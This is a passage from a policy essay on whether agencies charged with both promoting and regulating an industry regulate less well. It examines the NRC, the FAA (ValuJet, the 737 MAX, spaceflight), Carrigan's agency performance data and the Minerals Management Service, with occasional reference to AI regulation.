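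Congress split the AEC partly because of its conflict of interest and partly because the Arab oil embargo of 1973 had made energy research urgent. A 1974 congressional committee report on the Energy Reorganization Act gives its two purposes as bringing together scattered federal energy research and upgrading nuclear regulation. President Ford signed the Act in October 1974, and the new agencies opened the following January (Wellock and Boyle, *Atomic Fission*, 2025). The Energy Research and Development Administration took over the AEC's laboratories and development work and became part of the Department of Energy in 1977. The NRC took over licensing and regulation.

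The Act gave the NRC its own research office, so the head of a development programme could no longer decide how much to spend on the regulator's experiments. Congress abolished the Joint Committee in 1977 and in 1978 began protecting nuclear workers who reported safety problems. Any improvement in regulation after 1975 could be due as much to these changes as to the loss of the promotional duty.

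Congress left the promotional language in place, and the passage on encouraging widespread participation still appears in the US Code (2019). The dual mandate ended because different agencies took over promotion and regulation.

Splitting the AEC did not immediately produce a strict regulator. After a reactor core partly melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979, a commission appointed by President Carter and led by the mathematician John Kemeny found that some of the AEC's promotional philosophy still influenced the NRC, which had sometimes put the industry's convenience ahead of safety. Old habits cannot explain a later case, because by 2001 the NRC had gone more than 25 years without a promotional duty. That year it let the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio put off an inspection for several weeks. When workers inspected the reactor, they found that acid had eaten through the steel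 lid of its vessel, leaving a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. The NRC's inspector general concluded that a desire to spare the owner the cost of an early shutdown had largely driven the decision to allow the delay.

The National Interest's *AI Regulatory Lessons from the Atomic Age* (2025) recommends the 1954 framework as a model for AI, arguing that it encouraged commercial development under a single federal regulator and kept the technology safe. It credits the framework with successive generations of safe nuclear development, but for most of that time the regulator had no duty to promote the industry. The record is therefore poor evidence for making one agency responsible for both promotion and regulation.

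### Whether the NRC became too cautious

Many supporters of nuclear power think the split made regulation too cautious. President Trump's Executive Order 14300, signed in May 2025, states that between 1954 and 1978 the United States authorised 133 civilian reactors that companies went on to complete, but that only two of those authorised later had entered commercial operation. The order attributes this to a regulator that tried to protect Americans from remote risks without enough regard for the downsides of its caution.

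The dates fit that explanation poorly. The first period includes the NRC's first four years. Utilities ordered around 40 reactors in 1973 but only four in 1975, when the NRC had barely begun work, and orders had almost stopped by the time of the Three Mile Island accident. Growth in electricity demand fell from about 7% a year to less than half that rate after the oil embargo. High interest rates also made plants that took many years to build much more expensive. Utilities therefore had good reasons to stop ordering reactors, regardless of who regulated them.

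Regulation did raise the cost of reactors already under construction. After Three Mile Island, the NRC issued no operating licences for about eleven months. It then required changes to equipment, control rooms and training, some in half-built plants. Reactors that opened in the mid-1980s had often taken ten years or more to build, roughly twice as long as those that opened in the early 1970s. However, an agency with a promotional duty would also have had to respond to a partial meltdown, if only to maintain public confidence in nuclear power.

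Companies had complained about slow licensing under the AEC as well, even though the AEC had a duty to promote nuclear power. The average time to process a construction permit passed eighteen months in 1970. One utility executive called the process "a modern day Spanish Inquisition", and an industry audience gave a member of the Joint Committee a standing ovation when he suggested, half in jest, abolishing the safeguards committee.

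More recent projects help to separate the effects of licensing from those of cost. Between 2012 and 2018 the NRC approved the construction and operation of 14 large reactors. By 2025 utilities had completed two of them, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, years late and for more than twice the original budget. They had abandoned two others in South Carolina in 2017, after spending about $9 billion, and had not built the remaining ten. Low gas prices, weak demand and construction problems explain most of what happened after the NRC's approval.

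The complaint is stronger for new kinds of reactor. NuScale, a company that designs small reactors, says it spent over $500 million preparing its first application. The NRC certified the design in January 2023. That November, NuScale and a group of utilities cancelled the first planned plant because its expected cost had risen and too few customers had signed up. A cheaper review would have saved NuScale money but would not have solved the shortage of customers. The greatest harm from caution may be that some designs were never submitted because the review looked too expensive, but nobody can count those designs from application records.

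### Benefits return to the mandate

Congress responded to these complaints with the ADVANCE Act, which President Biden signed in July 2024. The House passed it by 393 votes to 13 and the Senate by 88 to 2. The act cut fees for companies developing advanced reactors and ordered the NRC to rewrite its mission statement to include regulating efficiently, in a way that did not "unnecessarily limit" nuclear energy or its benefits to society.

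The NRC's old mission statement was about protection. The one it adopted in January 2025 still begins with protecting public health and safety, but the agency is now to do this by "enabling the safe and secure use and deployment" of nuclear technology, for the benefit of society and the environment. The Act's supporters in both parties wanted more low-carbon electricity and feared losing reactor exports to Russia and China. Edward Markey, one of two senators who voted against it, objected that the NRC's duty was "to regulate, not facilitate".

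A mission statement cannot override the NRC's legal duty to ensure adequate protection of the public, but it could affect how officials understand that duty, since Congress never defined "adequate". In 1987 a federal appeals court ruled that the NRC could not consider cost when deciding what adequate protection required, but could when considering safeguards beyond that level. This is close to a limit-first rule. Weighing benefits would do little harm to safety if the NRC did so only when considering those additional safeguards, but it would do more harm if officials began to accept weaker protection as adequate because society needed the electricity.

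Executive Order 14300 goes further than the Act. It tells the NRC to consider the economic and national-security benefits of nuclear power alongside safety, health and the environment. It also sets an 18-month deadline for decisions on new reactors, and tells the agency to reconsider its radiation limits and to completely revise its rules within 18 months. Law360's *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs* says the order tells the agency to refocus on encouraging new nuclear power.

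In June 2025 the president dismissed NRC commissioner Christopher Hanson, who said he had been given no cause. The AI Now Institute's *Reinstate the Nuclear Regulatory Commission’s Independence* argues that the White House has gradually removed the agency's protection from politics. It objects to White House oversight of new rules, to the shorter deadlines, and to a requirement that the NRC consult the defence and energy departments on radiation limits. It says both departments lack relevant experience and have reasons to speed up the adoption of AI, which needs a great deal of electricity. None of these changes depends on a benefit clause, since a president could impose deadlines or dismiss commissioners at an agency whose mandate mentioned only safety.

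The new rules began to appear in 2026. In July, the agency proposed a 553-page revision of reactor licensing (Patel, 2026, *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*). *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) describes a September proposal that covers licensing and oversight at both existing and new plants and aims to remove outdated requirements and tie rules more closely to risk.

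In October, the NRC finished its first major change to reactor rules under the order. The change lets companies support a commercial application with test results and analyses from reactors that the Department of Energy or Department of War has already authorised. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *NRC Reviews of Reactor Designs Previously Authorized by U.S. Department of Energy* explains the rule's purpose using the new mission statement's phrase about use and deployment. Applicants must still meet the NRC's requirements and identify any differences in design, site or hazards that could affect safety, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026). The rule is compatible with a strict safety standard as long as the NRC checks those differences.

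In November the NRC narrowed the work of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which had pressed the AEC for better evidence on emergency cooling. The committee will concentrate on safety-significant issues, including those involving "truly novel or noteworthy" technology. Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) reports that the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said this would focus the committee's expertise where it mattered most and help the agency make timely decisions. The committee's chairman, Greg Halnon, supported the change. A panel drawn largely from the nuclear industry had given the AEC similar advice in 1965. Reviewing every routine application does take up experts' time, but with a narrower role for the committee, a problem in a familiar design may get less outside attention. The cooling systems that caused so much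 trouble in 1971 were in reactors that utilities were ordering by the dozen.

It is too early to tell whether the new duties have made reactors less safe, and serious accidents are too rare for accident records to show a change quickly. If each of about 94 American reactors has a one in 10,000 chance of serious core damage a year, the fleet has about a 91% chance of going ten years without such an accident. Doubling the risk would lower that chance to about 83%. Inspection findings, enforcement actions and formal dissents by NRC staff should give earlier warning, provided the agency keeps collecting and publishing them.

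No one yet knows whether considering benefits has changed the outcome of a licensing decision. The best evidence would be a case in which NRC staff judged protection inadequate but the commissioners approved the reactor anyway, citing its benefits, or one in which the NRC approved a reactor that the old rules would have rejected for no good safety reason. More construction would not by itself show that the reforms had worked, because utilities may order reactors to meet rising electricity demand from data centres, just as they stopped ordering them in the 1970s when demand slowed.

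## The Federal Aviation Administration before and after 1996

When Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission, it gave promotion and regulation to different agencies but left the promotional wording in the law. In 1996 it did roughly the reverse with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), deleting promotional wording but leaving the agency's functions unchanged. If the wording had been weakening safety work, the FAA should have become stricter afterwards. This is an imperfect test, because Congress deleted less than most accounts suggest.

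### Duties under the 1958 Act

In the *Federal Aviation Act of 1958*, Congress created the agency and listed five matters for its Administrator to treat as in the public interest. The first was regulating air commerce so as to "best promote its development and safety". The second was the "promotion, encouragement, and development of civil aeronautics". A later section directed the Administrator to "encourage and foster" aviation at home and abroad. The duty to promote aviation ranked equally with the duty to keep it safe, because the list put development and safety in the same phrase and gave no rule for conflicts between them.

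The Act also allowed the Administrator to delegate inspection, testing and the issuing of certificates to qualified private persons. This power was separate from the promotional wording, and it became more important than that wording when Boeing designed the 737 MAX.

### Accident rates under the dual mandate

Flying became much safer during the 38 years in which the FAA had its full promotional duty. In 1960 US airlines had 17 fatal accidents in about 1.1 billion miles, or 1.5 per 100 million miles. In 1990 they had six in about 4.9 billion miles, or 0.12 per 100 million. The rate varies a good deal from year to year, but a fall of about 90% is too large to be due to chance.

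Jet engines, better radar and devices that warn pilots of approaching ground account for much of the improvement, and the FAA required some of that equipment. Safer flying also attracts passengers, so an agency that wants more people to fly has a reason to prevent crashes. Promotion and safety work may therefore have been complements in the sense of the multitask model. This reasoning applies best to dangers passengers notice, and less well to poor maintenance at an airline that has not yet had a crash.

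In *Divided by Design*, an undergraduate history thesis, Woolard (2026) argues that lasting improvement required a different kind of separation, in which the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has investigated accidents since 1967 while the FAA has written the rules. An investigator that does not write the rules can criticise them more freely. But this division began in the same decades as the new technology, so the timing of the decline in accidents cannot show how much each contributed, or whether accidents would have fallen faster without the promotional duty.

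### ValuJet flight 592

On 11 May 1996 a ValuJet DC-9 crashed in the Florida Everglades about ten minutes after leaving Miami, killing all 110 people on board. ValuJet was a low-fare airline that had begun flying in October 1993 and had 51 aircraft by June 1996. SabreTech, one of its maintenance contractors, had sent chemical oxygen generators as cargo without the caps that stop them firing by accident. At least one went off and started a fire in a hold with no smoke detector or fire-suppression system.

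The NTSB's *In-Flight Fire and Impact with Terrain* (1997) blames SabreTech for the way it packed and labelled the generators, ValuJet for failing to oversee its contractors, and the FAA for not requiring smoke detection and fire suppression in such holds. It lists the FAA's weak monitoring of ValuJet's maintenance as a contributing cause.

By 1 May, FAA inspectors had carried out 306 inspections of ValuJet, but none of these were at SabreTech or the other contractors that did the airline's heavy maintenance. Another inspector, who was also responsible for 20 other repair stations and ten other aviation businesses, visited SabreTech every week to ten days. The FAA's review after the crash found that an airline's inspector did not always hear about problems found at the airline's contractors, partly because the agency's database did not link airlines to their contractors. These were failures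 of staffing and coordination that a regulator with only a safety mandate could easily have had too.

The FAA also had warnings about ValuJet. In mid-February, staff in Washington drafted a memo recommending that the agency consider recertifying the airline immediately. At a June hearing, published as the House of Representatives' *Aviation Safety* (1996), Representative James Oberstar said the memo had sat on a desk and never reached the agency's leaders. On 29 February the FAA inspectors responsible for ValuJet told the airline in writing that it did not appear to have "a structure in place to handle your rapid growth". They tightened its operating specifications but let it keep flying.

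The decision about cargo holds is the best candidate for a case of dilution. The NTSB recommended detection or extinguishing systems in 1988, but the FAA dropped the idea in 1993 after concluding that the cost to airlines outweighed the benefit. According to the Los Angeles Times (1997), the NTSB believed that with such systems flight 592 "would likely not have crashed". However, presidential orders require federal agencies to compare the costs and benefits of major rules whatever their mandates, so the FAA would probably have made the same comparison without a promotional duty. That duty may have made the agency more willing to accept the industry's side of the calculation, but the decision alone is not enough to establish this.

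### The charge against the dual mandate

After the crash, Transportation Secretary Federico Peña and the FAA's Administrator, David Hinson, insisted that ValuJet was safe. In mid-June, after an intensive inspection, the airline agreed to stop flying. Oberstar pointed out that at least 13 of the 34 incidents the FAA cited to justify the shutdown had happened before the crash. On 18 June Peña asked Congress to make safety the FAA's single primary mission. The Los Angeles Times (1996) remarked that this idea had "been around for years".

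Critics thought the mandate had shaped the agency's attitudes. The Christian Science Monitor's *A Call for FAA to Change, From Ground Up* describes complaints that a preference for promoting new airlines extended to the top of the FAA, whose head had run a low-cost start-up, Midway Airlines. But Peña and Hinson had defended ValuJet as safe and had not argued that cheap fares justified extra risk, so their statements don't clearly show the promotion mandate being used to excuse risk.

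Bud Shuster, who chaired the House transport committee, called the promotional clause "a red herring", arguing that the law already made safety the agency's prime mission. But the 1958 list gave safety no priority over development. His other complaints are harder to dismiss, and deleting a word from the statute would not fix what he described. He had heard that inspectors lacked training, that the least experienced inspectors were assigned to the least experienced airlines, and that some were afraid to report problems to their managers.

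The FAA did change some of its people and methods. Government Executive's *ValuJet Crash Claims More Victims* (1996) reports that Anthony Broderick, the official in charge of regulation and certification, resigned partly because Hinson was considering separating certification from inspection. The agency also began requiring airlines to audit major maintenance contractors before using them. It did so before Congress amended the mandate, so the crash explains the change better than the amendment does.

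Another argument at the hearing was that low fares save lives. Representative John Duncan warned that rules that drove low-cost airlines out of business would push travellers onto the roads, where nearly as many Americans died every four months as had died in US aviation accidents since the Wright brothers. Like the software repairs in Project Glasswing, this benefit is a reduction in harm, so a regulator could take it into account without having a duty to promote airlines.

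### What Congress changed

The US Congress amended the law in October 1996, in a section titled "Elimination of dual mandate". The "before" column below uses the wording of a 1994 restatement of the 1958 Act.

| Subject | Before October 1996 | After October 1996 |
|---|---|---|
| Priority in the Administrator's list | None | "safety and security as the highest priorities in air commerce" |
| Purpose of regulation | To promote the "development and safety" of air commerce | To promote "safety" |
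| Civil aeronautics | "promoting, encouraging, and developing" it | "encouraging and developing" it, "including new aviation technology" |
| Separate duty to encourage | The development of civil aeronautics and air commerce | The development of civil aeronautics and the safety of air commerce |

The first change is the most substantial because it ranks the duties, although it sets no limit on risk and gives no instructions for particular cases. The third is much smaller than it looks, because Congress deleted "promoting" but kept "encouraging and developing" and extended the clause to cover new technology. The House also wanted to remove promotional language from the separate duty, but the final Act followed the Senate's version, which kept it.

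Supporters described the change in much stronger terms. In remarks reproduced on govinfo, Senator Ron Wyden complained that the old law had required the FAA to "promote air commerce but keep an eye on safety", and Senator Olympia Snowe said that safety would now be the agency's "sole mission". But in their report on the final bill, congressional negotiators wrote that they did not intend to require any changes in the FAA's "current organization or functions". They wanted to address "public perceptions" that promotion could conflict with safety regulation.

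Later accounts often leave out part of this history. Lunken, in *What Prompted Congress to Change the FAA's Original 'Dual Mandate'?*, says that Congress removed the language about "promoting" aviation. That is true of the word in the Administrator's list, but the duty to encourage aviation is still in Title 49 of the US Code, and Congress has added to it. According to the Code, Congress told the Transportation Secretary in 2018 to "vigorously defend" approvals of American aerospace products abroad, and in 2024 it required the FAA to plan how to help the industry export new technology.

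The amendment is therefore a weak test of removing a benefit clause. If the FAA's conduct did not change, the reason may be that such clauses have little effect, or that most of this one survived.

Flying in the United States kept getting safer. In 1998 the FAA ordered airlines to fit fire detection and suppression systems in the kind of hold where the ValuJet fire had started. The risk of dying on a US commercial flight fell by about 83% between 1998 and 2008. The FAA attributes the fall to new aircraft, new regulations and the work of a joint government and industry team, which chose safety measures mainly by studying past accidents. The next section of the 1996 Act may also have helped by letting the FAA keep voluntarily submitted safety information confidential, so that people would keep submitting it. Both the team and the confidentiality rule relied on cooperation with the industry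 rather than greater distance from it. From February 2009 until January 2025, no accident on a US passenger airline killed more than one person. These figures exclude the two crashes that most damaged the FAA's reputation in that period, because they happened abroad.

### How the FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing launched the 737 MAX in 2011 to compete with a more efficient Airbus. The plane's larger engines sat higher and further forward than those on earlier 737s and tended to push the nose up in some manoeuvres. To counter this, Boeing added flight-control software called MCAS, which could move part of the tail to push the nose down without a command from the pilots.

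Boeing originally designed MCAS for rare manoeuvres at high speed. In 2016 it extended the system to low speeds and let it move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees at a time instead of 0.6. A single faulty sensor could now set it off, and it could act repeatedly. Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and respond within about four seconds.

Boeing employees did much of the checking on the FAA's behalf. Under rules the agency adopted in 2005, a manufacturer can select its own staff to approve parts of a design, and these employees report to company managers. About 1,500 people at Boeing worked under this arrangement, and an FAA office of roughly 45 oversaw them. By November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the MAX's 91 certification plans, which describe how each part of the aircraft will meet safety rules.

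Boeing did not send the FAA's certification engineers a safety assessment that reflected the more powerful version of MCAS. It also asked the FAA staff who decide on pilot training to leave the software out of the manual. They agreed, believing that MCAS activated only at high speed. The FAA certified the aircraft in March 2017.

On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing 189 people. A badly calibrated sensor had triggered MCAS, which pushed the nose down more than 20 times while the pilots fought it. The FAA reminded airlines how to respond to such a failure but let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. In December FAA analysts estimated that without a fix the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed after a similar failure, killing 157 people. The FAA grounded the aircraft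 three days later, after most other countries had done so, and kept it grounded for 20 months.

The FAA's decision to let the MAX keep flying after the first crash is in some ways more troubling than the original approval, because by then the agency knew about MCAS and had an estimate of the danger. It was betting that Boeing would finish the repair before the next failure, and instructions to pilots were supposed to protect passengers until then.

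### What the inquiries found

In October 2019 a panel of aviation authorities from ten jurisdictions reported that the FAA had too few specialists working on the MAX and did not adequately understand MCAS. The panel also saw signs that Boeing had put undue pressure on employees acting for the agency. In Boeing's own 2016 survey of such employees, 39% of those who answered said they had perceived undue pressure. Indonesian investigators blamed the design and certification of MCAS, but also found faults in Lion Air's maintenance and the crew's response.

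In September 2020 the Democratic majority on the House transport committee blamed the MAX crashes on Boeing's faulty assumptions and secrecy and on "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". It described cases in which FAA managers had overruled their own engineers after Boeing objected. That January, however, an advisory committee appointed by the Transportation Secretary had judged delegation to be effective and doubted that treating the MAX as an entirely new aircraft would have made it safer.

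A government can delegate certification work to save money, even if it has no duty to promote aviation. In March 2019 the FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, told senators that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do all the certification work itself. Woolard recounts that as early as 1988 Robert Crandall, the head of American Airlines, said years of underfunding had left the FAA understaffed.

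Delegation changes whose incentives matter. A Boeing engineer checking a Boeing aircraft works for a company that loses money on every late delivery, and amending the FAA's mandate doesn't change that. In the multitask model's terms, the FAA had handed part of its safety work to people whose employer offered a large reward for finishing quickly.

Congress added to the pressure by telling the FAA to streamline certification in 2012 and to make fuller use of delegation in 2018. President Trump signed the 2018 Act 24 days before the Lion Air crash, so it cannot have affected the original approval. But it shows that legislators were still asking the regulator to help manufacturers move faster two decades after the deletion.

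The 737 MAX case is strong evidence that deleting the word "promoting" was not enough to produce strict oversight, but much weaker evidence that promotional duties are harmless. The law still included a duty to encourage aviation, and officials may have kept habits from before 1996. Boeing also admitted, in a 2021 settlement with federal prosecutors, that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, and this deception could have misled a regulator with any mandate.

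### Certification since 2020

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which dealt mainly with delegation. The FAA must now approve the people a manufacturer chooses to act on the agency's behalf, and managers may not interfere with them. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information about systems that can move the flight controls without a pilot's command. The FAA must also examine new or unusual features before delegating the work on them. None of these measures depends on which goals the agency's mandate mentions.

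Boeing and the FAA continued to have problems after the 2020 Act. In January 2024 a panel blew out of the side of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight because Boeing workers had not replaced four bolts. The FAA then limited production of the MAX to 38 a month. In February an expert panel required by the Act reported that some Boeing employees doubted they could raise safety concerns without retaliation. In 2025 the NTSB blamed the blowout mainly on Boeing but also criticised the FAA's audits and enforcement.

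The FAA has since loosened some of these controls. In September 2025 it again let Boeing issue some of the certificates that declare individual aircraft safe to fly, a task the agency had taken over for the MAX in 2019. It argued that returning this work to Boeing would free inspectors to watch the factory floor. That is a reasonable safety argument if inspectors do spend their time there, which should eventually be possible to check in inspection records. In October the FAA raised the production limit to 42 a month. Bryan Bedford, the Administrator since July 2025, previously ran the airline Republic Airways, so the complaint about Hinson's background would also apply to him.

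The agency has another conflict of interest that the 1996 Act did not address: it both runs and regulates air traffic control. The Reason Foundation, which has long advocated separating the two roles, thinks this leads the agency to go easier on itself. After a 2009 crash near Buffalo, for example, the FAA began revising its rules on pilot fatigue. It made no similar effort for air traffic controllers when the NTSB found that a tired controller had been a factor in an earlier crash in Kentucky.

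This conflict drew more attention after January 2025, when an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan airport, killing 67 people. The NTSB found records of more than 15,000 close encounters between helicopters and airliners there in just over three years. The FAA had the data but had not acted on the pattern. The pressure in this case was to keep traffic moving, which an operator faces even without a mandate to promote an industry.

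### Commercial spaceflight

The FAA still has an explicit dual mandate for private rockets. In 1984 Congress told the Department of Transportation to "encourage, facilitate, and promote" commercial launches and to license them in a way that protects the public. The FAA took over both tasks in 1995. In 2006 Congress's auditors found no evidence that promotion had compromised safety, but they warned that conflicts could arise as space tourism grew.

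The promotional duty operates alongside a numerical risk limit. For each launch, the expected number of deaths and serious injuries among the public may not exceed one in 10,000, and no individual's chance of becoming a casualty may exceed one in a million. An official who wants to help a rocket company must do so within those limits. However, they apply to each launch separately, so the total risk can rise with the number of launches. If companies made 200 launches a year, each exactly at the limit of one in 10,000, the public could expect one casualty every 50 years. With 1,000 such launches a year, it could expect one every ten years.

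People on board have much less protection. Since 2004, Congress has largely barred the FAA from regulating their safety, to give the industry time to develop. The ban now runs until 2028. Passengers must instead be told about the risks and consent to them. Here the law does sacrifice some safety to promote the industry, but the people who bear the extra risk have agreed to it.

The best evidence of dilution comes from SpaceShipTwo, a rocket plane that broke up during a test flight in 2014, killing one of its two pilots. The co-pilot had unlocked part of the tail too early, and the builder had not properly considered that such a mistake could destroy the craft. The NTSB found that pressure to approve test permits within 120 days had interfered with the FAA's review. The FAA had also waived requirements for analysing human error, although the builder had not asked it to. But Congress had set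 the 120-day deadline, and an agency with only a safety mandate would have had to meet it too.

The FAA's disputes with SpaceX do not clearly show whether the agency favours promotion or safety. In December 2020 the company launched a prototype of its Starship rocket without the required approval of its blast damage estimate. The FAA required an investigation but imposed no fine. In September 2024 it proposed $633,009 in penalties for alleged licence violations in two launches from Florida. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, accused the agency of overreach and threatened to sue. SpaceX also complained that the FAA was delaying the next Starship flight, which the agency approved in October, weeks earlier than it had forecast.

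In March 2025 a SpaceX Starship broke up and scattered debris near busy air routes, disrupting about 240 flights. Two months later the FAA approved an increase from five to 25 Starship launches a year at SpaceX's Texas site. It also nearly doubled the area that aircraft had to avoid during the next flight. The FAA was protecting airline passengers by restricting air traffic, so airlines, which it also regulates, bore part of the burden of promoting commercial spaceflight.

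In August 2025 President Trump issued an order, *Enabling Competition in the Commercial Space Industry*, that aims to increase the number of launches substantially by 2030. It directed the Transportation Department to speed up or eliminate environmental reviews for launches and to reconsider the licensing rules. Processing paperwork faster need not endanger anyone if the casualty limits stay the same. Raising the limits would trade public safety for more launches, and outsiders could see how much safety the FAA had given up.

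## What comparisons of many agencies show

People study the Atomic Energy Commission and the FAA largely because of things that went wrong. Historians and congressional committees seldom examine agencies that combined similar duties without trouble. Judging whether the famous cases are typical requires comparing them with lesser-known agencies.

### Why famous cases can mislead

Suppose 40 of a country's 100 agencies have dual mandates, and one agency in ten has a disaster regardless of its mandate. Someone who studies only the ten disasters will find that about four involved agencies with dual mandates, and probably that all four had officials with a reason to go easy on the industry. The mandates made no difference here, but nobody could tell that without looking at the other 90 agencies.

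Legislatures also don't assign dual mandates at random. Congress gave agencies promotional duties for nuclear power and private rockets when both industries were young, dangerous and politically popular. New technologies tend to have more accidents, and an industry with political support can press a regulator for leniency whatever its mandate. A high accident rate under dual mandates might therefore reflect the industries rather than the mandates. But legislatures tend to split the dual-mandate agencies that perform worst, which biases the comparison in the other direction by leaving the better ones in it.

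Writers on AI regulation have mostly chosen their case studies by intuition, according to *AI-relevant regulatory precedents* (Anderson-Samways, Delaney and colleagues, 2024). The paper instead ranks US agencies on five measures, including the number of restrictions in their rules and the share of staff with doctorates. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the FAA both ranked in the top 5%, so they would be reasonable case studies even without their famous failures. The researchers dropped a sixth measure, intended to capture how far an agency's rules deal with rare but severe harms, because they could not get valid results.

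### Carrigan's study of federal agencies

*Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* (Carrigan, 2018) compared a broad set of US federal agencies and found that those with more programmes performed worse. Carrigan's 2012 dissertation gives detailed figures on the closely related question of whether agencies that combine regulation with other work perform worse than other agencies.

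The dissertation covers 144 agencies. Carrigan took his performance scores from the Program Assessment Rating Tool (PART), which President George W. Bush's budget office used from 2002 to 2008 to grade nearly every federal programme. He used only the part of each grade that measured whether a programme had met its goals, on a scale from 0 to 100. He averaged each agency's programme scores, giving better-funded programmes more weight. An agency counted as mixed if it ran at least one regulatory programme and at least one of another kind, such as research, lending or grants. The last column of the table comes from a government staff survey.

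| Type of agency | Number | Average score | Staff who strongly agreed that they knew how their work related to the agency's goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No regulation | 95 | 56.2 | 32% |
| Regulation only | 11 | 63.3 | 32% |
| Mixed | 38 | 47.9 | 29% |

Mixed agencies scored about nine points lower than the other two groups combined. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 2% of the time. When Carrigan adjusted for agencies' budgets and political leanings, the gap was 9.5 points, about a fifth of mixed agencies' average score. The gap was the same size when he compared agencies within the same department, which removes some of the differences between policy areas.

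The most useful comparison for deciding whether to split an agency is between mixed agencies and those that only regulate. That gap is larger, at about 15 points, but it is based on just 11 agencies. Many of the mixed agencies had no duty to promote an industry. An agency that regulates and gives out grants counts as mixed even if the grants go to people it doesn't regulate.

Mixed agencies scored 49.0 on regulatory programmes and 48.2 on the rest, so both kinds of work seem to suffer about equally. This goes against the usual account of dilution, since Biber's theory of neglected goals would predict lower scores on regulation. The result is real evidence against the claim that promotion usually wins, but not a refutation. The average could include some agencies that neglect regulation and others that neglect everything else. A neglected safety programme could also score well by setting itself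 easy goals.

### Supporting and restraining the same companies

Complexity alone doesn't explain the gap well. Carrigan repeated the test for six other kinds of programme, each time looking at agencies that combined that kind with different work. Only the agencies that provided services directly to the public scored significantly lower.

In the 2018 article, Carrigan traces much of the problem to conflicting relationships. An agency with many programmes is more likely to have to support and restrain the same people or companies. Its staff then become less sure of its priorities, which helps explain why it misses its goals. For example, an agency that inspects ships has this problem if it also lends money to the shipbuilders, but probably not if it also maintains lighthouses. A dual mandate creates this kind of conflict, so this finding is more relevant to benefit clauses than the general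 gap between mixed agencies and others.

Confusion among staff accounts for only a small part of the gap in the dissertation. The gap shrank from 9.5 points to 8.2 when Carrigan added the survey answers to his calculation, and it hardly changed when he compared agencies within the same department. Poor coordination, the other half of his later model, may explain some of the remainder. Another possible explanation is that legislatures combine duties in fields where good results are hard to achieve anyway.

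Carrigan advises reformers to concentrate on agencies with conflicting relationships and leave other mixed agencies alone. He also warns that the standard remedies have drawbacks. Ranking goals can lead staff to neglect those at the bottom, and separating conflicting missions can hurt coordination. A limit-first rule ranks goals, so the warning about neglect applies to it. Its supporters could answer that they would rather see benefits neglected than safety, but they should still expect some neglect of benefits.

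### What the scores leave out

The PART scores are a rough measure. Agencies with more conservative leanings scored higher under the Bush administration. The difference in leaning between the Department of Labor and the Department of the Interior corresponded to about 11 points, more than the gap Carrigan was studying, and he adjusted for this. GAO, the congressional auditor, found that subjective terms in the questionnaire led to inconsistent answers. Heinrich (2012) examined the evidence behind the scores of 95 health programmes and found that most of it was internal and qualitative. Such errors make a real gap harder to detect, but they would not create one unless examiners treated mixed agencies differently.

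The scores are also a poor guide to the risk of rare disasters, which is a more serious problem for questions about dangerous technologies. A programme that inspects every oil rig on schedule meets its goal, even if its inspectors don't understand the rigs' new equipment. Counting disasters would not help much either. Carrigan's 38 mixed agencies provide 266 agency-years over PART's seven years. If each agency had a one in 200 chance of a disaster each year, the expected total would be about 1.3 disasters. If mixed mandates doubled that chance, the expected total would rise to about 2.7, and luck could easily produce a difference that small.

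### The Minerals Management Service

Unlike scores, case studies can show how a conflict works inside an agency. The US Minerals Management Service leased offshore areas to oil companies, collected the government's share of the revenue and regulated the companies' safety. In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers, and about 4.9 million barrels of oil spilled into the Gulf of Mexico.

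Interior Secretary James Watt had created the Service in 1982 because the earlier division of duties was working badly. The Bureau of Land Management sold offshore leases, while the US Geological Survey supervised the drilling and collected the royalties. An independent commission found that the Survey was losing several hundred million dollars a year, partly because companies took oil without reporting it. A congressional committee supported combining the work and blamed the old arrangement for "neglect, duplication, and turf wars".

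After the Deepwater Horizon explosion, critics blamed the Minerals Management Service's combination of missions. Strict regulation could slow drilling and so reduce revenue, and Congress let the Service cover a substantial part of its budget from the revenue it collected. Secretary Ken Salazar said the Service had "three distinct and conflicting missions". Some of its own scientists complained that managers gave too little weight to environmental risks when leasing offshore areas.

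The inspector general's reports that had made the Service notorious are weaker evidence about its mandate. The worst misconduct was in a programme that sold oil the government had received as royalties and had no part in regulating rigs. Staff there accepted trips and parties from oil companies, and two admitted to brief sexual relationships with industry contacts. Staff at a Louisiana office that oversaw drilling also took gifts, including hunting trips, until about 2007, but this was ordinary regulatory capture rather than an effect of the dual mandate. One of them explained that most inspectors had worked for oil companies and had grown up in the same towns as company staff.

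Carrigan disputes the idea that revenue collection weakened safety regulation, because the Service kept the two apart. In 2008, about 56% of the Service's accounting and budget staff worked in Colorado and fewer than 1% in Louisiana, while 69% of its engineers and investigators worked in Louisiana and 5% in Colorado. He concludes from records of congressional hearings and budgets that the revenue work explains little of the lax regulation.

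Safety staff worked closely with leasing staff, but Carrigan argues that the Service favoured drilling mainly because politicians and the public wanted more of it. If so, a separate safety agency would have faced the same pressure.

Carrigan's case is stronger on revenue than on leasing, because the director in charge of safety was also responsible for selling leases. Even on revenue, hearings and staff locations may be incomplete evidence. According to the Cato Institute's review of his later book, a 1995 law on deepwater royalties gave the Service a mission to increase leasing, and bringing in money for Congress helped secure the agency's future. Its leaders could have cared about that no matter how far apart the two divisions were.

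### The split and the reunion

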